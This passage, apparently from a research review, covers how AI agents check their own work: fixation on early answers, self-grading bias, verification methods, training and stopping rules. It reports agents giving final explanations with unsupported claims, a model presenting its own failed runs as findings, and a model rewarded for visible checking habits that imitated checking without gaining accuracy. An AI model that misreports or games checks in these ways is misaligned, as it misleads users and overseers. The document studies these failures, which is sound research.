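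Bias toward an early answer may also be why an agent fails to find a document. An agent that searches only for Ding Yongdai is unlikely to come across a page about Li Jianyi's role. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna missed most of the counter-evidence because it kept searching for the name the user had suggested. Liu, Zhu and colleagues looked at cases where an agent never retrieved a document containing the answer. In 55% to 67% of those cases, the agent retrieved no relevant document at all. They suspect that some of these agents had fixated on a wrong first hypothesis, and they recommend breaking that habit in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in particular.

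The data on queries can't show whether the agents moved on from an early wrong answer. Five of the six agents repeated a query almost word for word in no more than 1.5% of their steps, but the program that counted repeats compared only the words. An agent that changes "Ding Yongdai alcoholic 2012" to "Ding Yongdai drunkard 2012" is still testing the same idea about the same man. Yet the two queries share only three of five distinct words, and this 60% overlap is well below the 85% that counts as a repeat.

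Bias toward an earlier answer doesn't explain every error an agent makes when it has the right document. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the documents containing the answers, with no search history or earlier candidate answer, it still got about one question in eight wrong. Formatting also accounts for some errors. About 20% of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers closely resembled the official answer and differed mainly in details such as punctuation or extra text.

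Together with the labels from Yen and colleagues, these results suggest that failing to find evidence causes more wrong answers than fixating on one candidate. However, the two studies used different models, and the categories overlap. Nobody has yet counted how many of the runs that missed the right document did so because the agent was pursuing a wrong candidate.

### When settling early is the better strategy

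Committing to a candidate early isn't a mistake in itself, because an agent needs something to test and a search that never settles can fail just as badly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues show this with two agents of similar accuracy. GLM 5.1 tends to settle on a candidate and check it, while Kimi K2.6 jumps between ideas more often. GLM 5.1 correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and the reverse was true for 68.

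One question required identifying the author of a 2020 article through an interview. GLM 5.1 identified the interviewer first, used that to find the author, and reached the correct answer after 37 searches. On the same question, Kimi K2.6 guessed at details later in the chain of clues, such as the video game *Animal Crossing*, and changed direction 54 times. It made 90 searches without finding the author.

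The same habit led GLM 5.1 to a wrong answer on another question, which asked for the official bird of a state. The question gave clues about the capital's fifth-tallest building, the state's population growth, the year its governor married and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, the bird of Idaho, which borders Canada. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state could be outside the United States and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then found a way to make every other clue fit and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 tested possible states against the clues one by one and found Idaho with almost the same number of searches.

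GLM 5.1 checked its answer against the clues, but the check confirmed the answer because the agent adjusted its reading of each clue to suit Uttarakhand. More searching about Uttarakhand probably wouldn't have helped. Comparing Uttarakhand with even one American state on the same clues might have shown how poorly it fit.

### Answers that claim more than the search found

The user may see none of this in the final answer. In the example about the Kenyan actor, Yen and colleagues show a possible final answer stating that the Filipino singer Angeline Quinto "satisfies every clue" and explaining how. Nothing the agent had retrieved supported two of the four statements in that explanation.

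To measure how common this is, they had a language model split each final explanation into at most ten simple statements and look for support for each one in the agent's search results and pages. The first column below gives the average share of unsupported statements in runs that gave a wrong answer. The other columns cover all 300 questions, and the last is calculated by subtracting right answers and refusals from the total.

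| | Unsupported statements in wrong answers | Declined to answer | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 56.7% | 1.0% | 92% |
| Search-o1 | 46.8% | 4.3% | 47% |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 96.2% | 32.3% | 48% |
| SLIM | 19.0% | 27.7% | 16% |

An unsupported statement may still be true, because the model may have learned the fact in training. But when an agent states that a candidate meets one of the question's conditions, a reader will naturally assume that the agent looked it up. In three of the four systems, roughly half or more of the statements behind a wrong answer were unsupported.

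Yen and colleagues attribute SLIM's lower figure to its design, which lets the agent choose which pages to open and so keeps irrelevant text out of its context. SLIM also declined to answer much more often than Search-o1, which probably removed many runs in which it would otherwise have had to invent support. As a result, about 77% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 50% for Search-o1, although the two systems' overall accuracy differed by less than eight points.

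In 30.7% of all its runs, SLIM still didn't give the right answer even though it appeared in the search results or pages. These were about 70% of the runs it failed to answer correctly. This is consistent with the finding by Liu, Zhu and colleagues that many agents never retrieve an answer-bearing document, because a page can mention the right name without showing that it fits the question. Nick Mutuma's Wikipedia page turned up in the example search, but an agent looking for a Filipina actress had little reason to read it closely.

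## Are models more lenient towards answers they wrote themselves?

An agent may keep a wrong answer because it judges its own work more leniently, or because the answer would convince it no matter who wrote it. The software labels each turn in a conversation as the user's or the model's, so researchers can test for leniency by putting the same wrong answer in either kind of turn and seeing whether the model responds differently. Comparing how a model judges its own answers with how it judges other people's can't separate the two explanations, because the answers also differ.

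Xiao and Yu ran a similar test with earlier search steps and found no effect of authorship, but they measured where agents searched next, not how strictly agents judged an answer.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open-weight models that either weren't reasoning models or had reasoning switched off. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 is and the answer given is 3. When the wrong answer was in the user's message, the model replied that the answer was 2 and explained how addition works, but when the same words were in the model's own turn, it ended the turn without correcting the mistake.

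The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions with simple slips, 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a reasoning error, and 448 maths solutions with errors that language models had really made. Tsui measured how often a model reached the right answer despite the error and defined

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

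DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model that Tsui included for comparison, reached the right answer on the trivial questions 90.6% of the time when the user had made the mistake and 46.2% of the time when the mistake was in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 46.2/90.6, or 49%, so it missed about half the corrections it could make when the mistake was the user's. On the 448 maths solutions, its accuracy was 49.1% for the user's mistakes and 48.9% for its own, a blind spot of less than 1%. The model failed on about half of these errors wherever they appeared, so a small blind spot doesn't mean that a model corrects itself well.

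The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models but varied widely. On the trivial questions, it was 83% for Llama-3.1-8B and 18% for Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui tested Claude Sonnet 4 separately and found a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3% with its reasoning mode off, not far below the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. The models were therefore capable of fixing most of these errors.

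It is less clear whether this counts as leniency. A model has to respond to a user's message, but after finishing an answer in its own turn, it would naturally stop. Much of the blind spot may therefore come from models never starting a check, rather than from checking and approving the answer. That would also explain why "Wait" works so well, since it keeps the model from ending its turn.

Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results can't show how many right answers "Wait" would turn into wrong ones. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiment, a cue to reconsider changed right answers to wrong ones almost as often as it changed wrong answers to right ones.

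The effect is also much smaller for errors that a model made itself. Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected in their own output and moved them into a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. It is also a fair estimate of how much better a model gets at catching its errors when only the position of its answer changes.

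### Why position matters

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, or training it further on example conversations. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, and the typical example contained none. The typical example contained 30 such words in one large dataset of solutions written by reasoning models and 170 in another. An assistant trained on polished answers has therefore had almost no training in correcting itself partway through an answer.

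To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, even though the tests were mostly mathematical and more than 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical parts of the dataset. Reasoning models also had little or no blind spot on average.

In a second experiment, Tsui changed the model's internal activity without changing the text. He measured the average difference in activity between reading an error in the model's own turn and reading it in the user's message, then subtracted that difference while the model processed an error of its own. This led Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to correct more errors, while random changes of the same size generally had little effect. This is good evidence that position causes part of the blind spot, at least in these two small models. "Wait" hardly shifted the activity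 in this direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. Each step of writing multiplies the disturbance by a matrix, and the product of all these matrices has a spectral radius, ρ, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, the disturbance eventually fades. If ρ is 1 or more, some errors persist, and Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs in exactly these cases, because the error has made its own continuation look likely. A word such as "Wait" pushes the state by a relative amount κ, between 0 and 1, and triggers a correction if

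κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

This condition fails in the cases it is supposed to explain. With ρ = 1.2, the threshold is −0.2/2.2, or about −0.09. Since κ can't be negative, any word would trigger a correction. The proof derives the opposite condition, with κ below the threshold, and then reverses it with a verbal argument. Under the opposite condition, no word could help a model with a blind spot.

The account of the blind spot also has a problem. It assumes that a user's error enters the model as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance, but in the experiment Tsui inserted both as fixed text. Petrova and Vejsiu report predictions within 3.2% of measured blind spots, but a close fit doesn't correct the mistaken assumption in the proof. For now, the training-data explanation therefore has much better support.

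### When the model has to give a verdict

Tsui's measure can't distinguish a model that judges leniently from one that never started judging. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided this problem by asking for a rating every time. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. The benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. To get plenty of plausible but incorrect patches, the researchers chose problems that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve.

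The model rated its own patch in one of three settings: the same turn in which it wrote the patch, the next turn of the same conversation, or a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. The measure used to score the ratings was AUROC, which here is the chance that a random working patch has a higher rating than a random failing one. It is the same statistic as the AUC used for search graphs.

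| Where the model rates its patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, patch in the user's message | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Next turn of the same conversation | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The drop came mainly from failing patches. When GPT-5 rated its own code in the conversation that produced it, its ratings of failing patches rose much more than its ratings of working ones. A check with a fixed pass mark would therefore catch fewer failing patches, while wrongly rejecting only slightly fewer working ones.

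Placing a patch as if the rater had written it wasn't enough to produce the effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches placed this way, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across pairs of models, the bias was strongest when the same model wrote and rated the answer. A developer who tests a checker on another model's code could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 but get 0.89 in use, when the checker rates its own code.

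The drop may be a different size in ordinary coding work. Wang and colleagues found that a passing test revealed little about agents' code, so an AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a model that only reads a patch. The failing patches may have been unusually easy to recognise. Khullar and colleagues also tested only short exchanges, not long agent trajectories.

Telling the model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. In a new conversation, average ratings were typically within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues ran both tests on ratings of security risk, so the results may not hold exactly for ratings of correctness.

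Reasoning models had almost no blind spot in Tsui's experiment, but Khullar and colleagues found the bias in reasoning models such as GPT-5. These results are compatible because reasoning models have learned to start a check without being asked, but can still judge their own work too leniently during it.

### Leniency in a fresh context

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Verification Mirage* that models are more lenient towards their own answers even in a new conversation, so an answer's position in the conversation can't be the whole explanation. They tested six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged finished answers in a fresh context, where it saw the image and the question but not who had written the answer. The models accepted roughly seven in ten of their own wrong answers.

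To test whether the models favoured their own errors over other models' errors, the researchers had every model judge 20,394 wrong answers from all six. Some models accept almost anything and some write especially convincing errors, so they adjusted for both. After adjustment, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

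Perhaps models just like their own answers, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues checked this with 1,200 answers, half of them right. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers:

| | Own wrong answers | Own right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | +36.0 | +10.0 | +26.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | +18.7 | +4.8 | +13.9 |
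| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | +18.1 | +8.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +14.0 | +13.1 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | +13.0 | +14.0 | −1.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | +5.8 | +12.9 | −7.1 |

There is strong evidence that models favour their own answers, but not that they favour their wrong answers more than their right ones. On average, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but without Gemma the difference would be about 3 points. When the researchers compared odds instead of percentage points, none of the six differences was statistically significant, and four were slightly in the opposite direction. The scale matters because the models already accept most right answers, which leaves less room for a preference to raise the percentage.

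Larger models differ in how lenient they are towards their own answers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 marked steps in their own and each other's solutions to recent competition problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these 200 solutions. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions.

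GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so this apparent leniency may simply mean that Gemini's mistakes are subtle. The comparison does support the conclusion that GPT-5 was the more reliable critic of its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step as correct regardless of the author, so its results provide little evidence about favouritism.

Pandit and colleagues also report that the models usually marked a larger share of their own steps accurately than they had got right, and they take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a low standard, because a checker can meet it by approving every step. If 60% of the steps in a solution are right, that checker will mark 60% of them accurately.

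Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own output and sometimes increased it. This may happen because a model fails to recognise what makes another output better, rather than because it favours its own work.

A model can also overlook a flaw in its own work without favouring that work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It misread these failures as evidence of what the models could do and presented them as a key finding.

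### What a fresh context can remove

There are four plausible reasons why a model passes its own errors, and a fresh context deals with only some of them.

Asking for the verdict in a new conversation removes the effect of conversational position, because the answer now arrives in a user's message. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, that effect accounted for the whole difference between an AUROC of 0.89 and one of 0.99. Asking in the same conversation takes less computation, because the computer can reuse its processing of the earlier text, but the check is weaker.

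A deeper cause of this leniency is that training data contains too few corrections. Checking an answer in a fresh context avoids the problem, but the model still won't interrupt itself the next time it makes a mistake in its own turn. Training on examples of correction can change that behavior.

Models may also favour their own answers because the wording is familiar. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and a model's own text is usually very predictable to it. Moving an answer to a new conversation doesn't change its wording, so familiarity could explain why Jin and colleagues found favouritism when authorship was hidden. It can't by itself explain why the same patch got different ratings in different positions, though it might contribute if it helps a model recognise the patch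 as its own. A checker from another developer should reduce the effect, but a closely related model may share it.

Gaps in knowledge, such as a false date learned in training, also remain after the move. Jin and colleagues can't tell how much of the favouritism comes from these gaps and how much from style, because a model's own errors tend to reflect both.

Hiding the draft helps show how much these gaps matter. A 2023 variant of Chain-of-Verification hides it, which stops a model from copying its own mistake but can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

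Jin and colleagues tested the same idea on images in 2026. They had models retry 1,503 problems they had answered wrongly, without seeing their first attempts. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right. About 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and the remaining 16% were wrong in another way or unclear. Copying from the draft was therefore only a small part of the problem for these models. Similarly, Tsui's models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors when these were moved to a user's message, and Song found that a fresh session barely improved Claude Opus 4.6's reviews. However, the models in the image experiment were small, and reading a scan is a different skill from recalling a fact, so larger models working with text may recover more.

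### Asking a narrower question

Solving the problem again gives the model another chance to make the same mistake. Jin and colleagues therefore built MirageCheck, which tries to find the one observation that would settle the matter. Suppose a model has said that a shadow is in the left lung. MirageCheck re-examines an answer that has passed an ordinary check, in three stages:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If it now says the right lung, it turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on.
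2. In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what it observes.
3. The model reads that observation alongside the two answers, in random order and without knowing which came first, and picks the one that the observation supports. The original answer passes only if the model picks it.

The second answer determines what to look at but doesn't count as a vote against the first. The table compares MirageCheck with other checks that used the same models. The rates are averages over six models and five datasets, calculated from the balanced accuracy and false-acceptance figures in the paper. The last column shows how much a pass raises the odds that an answer is right.

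| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer directly | 27% | 16% | 1.15 |
| Solve again without the answer, then compare | 10% | 5% | 1.06 |
| Describe the relevant evidence first, then judge | 41% | 26% | 1.26 |
| MirageCheck | 60% | 38% | 1.57 |

Solving the problem again worked less well than judging the answer directly, because when the model repeated its error, the matching answers looked like agreement. MirageCheck caught more than twice as many errors as the direct check, but it rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

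That trade-off shows when the models act on the verdicts. Over five rounds of checking and revising, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the direct check but finished at 41.3% with MirageCheck. MirageCheck prevented the decline but spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, a modest benefit for several extra calls to the model.

The separate verifiers in Zeng and colleagues' search experiments raised accuracy, but they also looked up new evidence. A small test by Jin and colleagues suggests why that matters. Five models judged statements about where a marked region lay in an image, such as whether its centre was left or right of the middle. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of cases with no help, and in 44% when given a true but irrelevant fact, the region's height in the image. Giving them the horizontal position, which settles the question, raised accuracy to 57%, but they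 still failed to give the right verdict in more than four cases in ten.

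## Can training improve self-checking, and when should an agent stop?

Most of the remedies so far, including MirageCheck, change the steps a model follows without changing the model. Training can change the model itself so that it checks better without special instructions. This improvement is hard to show, because training usually improves a model's first answers too, which raises final accuracy even if checking hasn't improved.

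### A teacher that takes over halfway

Luo and colleagues followed their diagnosis of command-line agents with a training method called Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation. A weaker model, the student, learns from a stronger one, the teacher. The students were three Qwen3.5 models and the teacher was GLM-5.2. The method has four steps:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate answer, right or wrong.
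2. The teacher takes over in the same environment, with the student's record in view. A temporary instruction tells it to check the work, repair any fault and check again.
3. The researchers grade the result and keep the trajectory only if it passes.
4. They delete the temporary instruction and train the student on the trajectory. The student reads its own part as context but learns to imitate only the teacher's part.

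Under the temporary instruction, an earlier statement that the work is finished doesn't count as evidence, and a check must not take its expected result from the code it is testing. When a check fails, the teacher has to work out whether the fault is in the work or in the check before changing anything. These rules address several of the failures seen in coding agents, but not the shop discount, where the agent misread the request.

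In ordinary distillation, the teacher does the whole task, so the student's training examples only show a strong model checking its own work. GLM-5.2's first candidate was right 45% of the time on TerminalBench, compared with 12% for Qwen3.5-9B. Training examples built from the teacher's candidates therefore contain fewer errors than the student will make itself, and probably different ones.

To test whether this matters, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, the student, on four sets of trajectories that differed only in which model had written the first part. The student scored 33.3% after training on trajectories it had begun itself, about 31.5% when a larger Qwen model had begun them, and 29.2% when the teacher had. Scores varied by several points between runs, so only the gap between the student's and the teacher's openings offers any real evidence of a difference.

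The main experiment compared the method with ordinary distillation on the same tasks, with the same number of examples:

| | TerminalBench: original model | Ordinary distillation | New method | SWE-bench Verified: original model | Ordinary distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
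| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On TerminalBench, the new method scored 9.7 to 16.9 points higher than the original models and 4.5 to 8.6 points higher than ordinary distillation. The training tasks were all command-line work, so SWE-bench Verified was a test of whether the training damaged other skills. Ordinary distillation lowered scores on it substantially, while the new method lowered them little or not at all.

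To find out where the gains came from, Luo and colleagues graded the first candidates again. The first and last rows below follow from their averages over the three models:

| | Original models | Ordinary distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate right | 17.3% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
| Net gain after the first candidate | 19.7 points | 24.0 points | 27.0 points |
| Final answer right | 37.1% | 42.7% | 49.8% |
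| Net share of wrong candidates fixed | 24% | 29% | 35% |

So checking and repair together improved. The trained models fixed a net 35% of their wrong candidates, up from 24%, and made a correct candidate wrong on fewer than 2% of tasks. But Luo and colleagues don't report separate detection and repair rates for these models, so they may be catching more errors, fixing more of the ones they catch, or both.

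The new method beat ordinary distillation by 7.1 points, of which 4.1 came from better first candidates and only 3.0 from later steps. This is surprising because the student never practised writing first candidates. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check affects earlier decisions. A simpler possible explanation is that repairs often involve rewriting part of the solution, so the student also learned how a stronger model writes code. Training on maths solutions that contain a lot of reflection also improved mainly the first answers.

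### Rewarding good judgement of search results

A research agent also has to judge the pages it finds. Several agents in Xiao and Yu's experiment opened the right document but still gave the wrong answer. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, to judge the pages it retrieves. A typical question is how long the eggs of a pictured bird take to hatch, so the model has to identify the bird and then look up the answer.

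After each search, the model had to mark every result with a 1 (useful) or a 0 (not useful) before doing anything else. Only during training, GPT-5 marked the same results after being given the correct answer, and the model earned more reward the more closely its marks matched GPT-5's. The program multiplied this part of the reward by the correctness of the final answer, so good marks earned nothing if the answer was wrong.

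The trained model answered 65.3% of the questions on its main benchmark correctly, compared with 56.4% for a similar model trained without the marks. It also searched on 61% of questions instead of 80%. Part of the gain came from another reward term, which penalised searching on questions the model could already answer. A version with this penalty but without the marks reached 59.9%.

It is less certain whether the model got better at judging evidence. On 5,490 search results, it rejected 42% of those GPT-5 rated useless and only 3% of those GPT-5 rated useful. If these were checks on answers, that would be a low detection rate with very few false alarms. These rates can't show an improvement because there are no matching figures from before the training, but there is some indirect evidence of one. When the model had written a good query and received at least one useful result, it gave a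 wrong answer 29.1% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the model trained without the marks.

This is also a check on sources rather than on the model's own answer. A model could learn to discard irrelevant pages and still keep a wrong answer when a relevant page contradicts it.

### Training on searches that include checking

In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) began by having a language model compare 500 pairs of searches in which Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B didn't. The comparisons yielded four habits of successful agents: verifying information across sources, weighing the authority of sources, adapting the search to earlier results, and recovering from mistakes.

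They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on Gemini searches that showed all four habits, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. The model averaged 22.3% on three web benchmarks, compared with 13.9% after reinforcement learning alone. It averaged 20.0% when the first stage instead used searches that had ended in right answers, whatever habits they showed.

Surprisingly, the example searches didn't have to reach correct answers. After reinforcement learning, models trained on searches that showed the four habits but ended in wrong answers scored 23.5%, and models trained on successful ones scored 23.6%. The models evidently learned how to search rather than a set of answers.

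But that way of searching may have little to do with catching errors. The examples with all four habits averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for the merely successful ones. After training on them, the model searched more and was more likely to find the right answer at least once in eight attempts. Longer and more varied searching could explain much of the gain, and the study measures only how often a habit appears, without tracking how often it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

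Two further results show that counting habits is a poor guide to accuracy. With reinforcement learning alone, the share of searches in which Qwen3-1.7B recovered from a mistake fell from 39.7% to 11.2% even though its accuracy rose, perhaps because it made fewer mistakes to recover from. When Jin and colleagues added a reward for showing the habits, the model learned to imitate checking without answering more accurately. The share rose to 86.5%, but the model scored only 7.8% on GAIA, compared with 11.7% or 16.3% (the paper gives both figures) without that reward.

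### Training a model to grade its own proofs

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) instead rewards a model for judging its own proofs accurately. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to find faults in written mathematical proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. It also checked whether the faults the verifier named were real, since the verifier could otherwise invent faults and still be rewarded for giving the right score. DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a model to write a proof and grade it. The model earned reward for both a good proof and an accurate grade, so admitting a flaw earned more than calling a flawed proof correct.

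The trained model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, using a great deal of computation. Those scores reflect both better proofs and better grading. DeepSeek also found that the proofs the model rated highest were better than its average proof, which is more direct evidence that its grades are informative. However, the trained verifier judged the proofs in that comparison, so the comparison would miss any error that both models overlook.

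Of these four approaches, this one comes closest to training a self-check whose verdict depends on whether the answer is right. But it relies on proofs having faults that a reader can find by reading them, whereas a research agent's wrong answer may look as complete as a right one.

### What happens when a model skips its checks

Every re-check takes time and tokens, and most of them change nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* tried removing them. GPT-5 first sorted the reflective steps in models' maths solutions into "rethinks", which try a new approach, and "rechecks", which test an earlier result. It labelled a recheck corrective only if the model replaced a wrong result with a right one. It labelled all other rechecks confirmatory, including those that approved a wrong result or introduced a new error.

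A person labelled 1,000 reflective steps and classed 482 as rechecks, of which 54 (11%) were corrective. The models also reflected most on Math500, the easier benchmark, so their checks weren't concentrated on the problems where they made the most mistakes.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to spot the sentence in which a model begins a recheck. In one setting, the program interrupted every recheck by inserting a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. In the selective setting, it first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks among about 10,000 past ones, and interrupted only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. These are the average changes over five maths benchmarks:

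| | All rechecks: accuracy | All rechecks: length | Selective: accuracy | Selective: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11% | +0.5 points | −9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | −11% | −0.9 points | −8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −13% | +0.6 points | −9% |

Few rechecks correct anything, but those that do help accuracy, which fell for all three models when the program interrupted every recheck. The selective method avoided most of that loss, though changes of half a point in either direction could easily be due to chance. The paper reports savings of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, but that figure comes from interrupting every recheck on Math500, where Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 points. The selective method's largest saving was 16.8%.

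Cutting everything after the first answer shortens solutions more but also lowers accuracy more. When Kang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, its solutions became 30% shorter and its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. This also removed the rethinks, where more of the corrections may happen.

A weakness of the selective method is that it may skip the steps where the model most needs a better check. If a model keeps re-checking a certain kind of step and missing the error, the record will show that those checks change nothing, so the method will tend to skip them to save tokens.

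### Searches the agent didn't need

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures two kinds of wasted search by research agents. An unnecessary search looks up something the model already knows, and a redundant one continues after the agent has enough evidence. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers encourages both, because wasted searches don't reduce the reward. In the paper's training run, the model had almost stopped answering without a search by step 50, and about half of its searches were eventually redundant.

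Tang and colleagues tried to curb excessive searching with a fixed penalty per search, but the model learned to avoid searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. The right number of searches also kept changing, because the share of questions the model could answer from memory rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300.

Their own method works out the penalty afresh for each question by having the current model answer it several times with search and several times without:

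- If at least two attempts without search are right, every search counts against the agent.
- If only attempts with search are right, the agent pays for each search beyond the smallest number used in a right attempt.
- If the attempts don't settle the matter, there is no penalty.

The penalty applies only to correct answers, and only after a first training stage in which the model learns to search freely. Without that stage, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

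With the full method, Qwen2.5-3B made 1.13 searches per question and was 2.2 points more accurate than the best competing system, which made 1.89. For the 7B model, the reduction in searches was larger (0.97 compared with 2.19), but accuracy was 1.1 points lower than the best competitor's. Only 6.3% of the 7B model's searches were redundant.

A search made to double-check an answer is redundant by this definition whenever the answer turns out to be right, which the agent can't know beforehand. If one lucky attempt stops after a single search, all the others are judged against it. The method therefore trains agents to check less. This may do little harm on questions that need about one search, but it could seriously hurt accuracy on BrowseComp, where early candidates are often wrong.

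### Rules for stopping

An agent that can't tell whether its answer is right needs some other reason to stop. One option is to stop when evidence supports every condition in the task. FineVerify does this for search questions, and Luo and colleagues instructed their teacher to do the same for command-line work. Under their instruction, evidence counts only if the agent collected it after its last relevant change, because a repair can break something that passed earlier.

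On tasks that all versions of a model solved, students trained on the teacher's work took 12% to 36% fewer turns than the original models. They also processed slightly to considerably fewer tokens in total, although they wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. Nobody tested the stopping rule on its own, so it may not have caused these reductions.

The rule fails if the agent has misread a condition, as GLM 5.1 did when it settled on Uttarakhand. It can also keep an agent searching indefinitely when the answer is right but one condition is impossible to confirm, as with the mammography figures for Finland.

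An agent can also check its answer only when its confidence is low. This requires its stated confidence to reflect how likely it is to be right. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* that small models need training to do this. They had each model answer a maths problem ten times and used the percentage of right answers as the target confidence, so a problem solved seven times out of ten got a 70. They then trained the model only to state that number.

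Before training, Llama-3.2-3B gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 51% of the time, no better than chance. After training, it did so 81% of the time. Signs of self-checking also appeared in 20% of its GSM8K solutions, up from less than 1.5%, mostly where its confidence was low, although none of the training targeted its reasoning. Its GSM8K accuracy rose only from 68.7% to 71.3%, so most of the new checks can't have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

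Jang and colleagues then used the number to trigger retries. When the model reported a confidence of about 30 or less, the program prompted it to try another approach. This happened on 226 GSM8K questions, for a net gain of 106 right answers, or about eight percentage points over the whole test. This kind of trigger works well because most low-confidence answers are wrong, so retrying them puts few right answers at risk. The experiment did not test a retry without the message about confidence, so part of the gain may come simply from trying again.

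The trigger never starts a check when the model is confident but wrong, which often happens when it has misread the question or learned a false fact in training. The trigger can also start a check that doesn't end. Some of the model's low-confidence solutions turned into very long, repetitive loops.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as two rounds of checking or 50 searches. It guarantees that the agent stops, and it can be small because later rounds add less. In the running example, where each round cuts the distance to the break-even point to 65% of its previous value, two rounds achieve 58% of the possible gain and four achieve 82%. Real agents can stop improving sooner, as DeepVerifier did after two to four rounds.

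A fixed budget allows the agent as much work on a question it answered correctly right away as on one where it hasn't yet found the right document. It works better as a limit on one of the other rules, or on a single line of search, as in TreeSeeker's forced reset.
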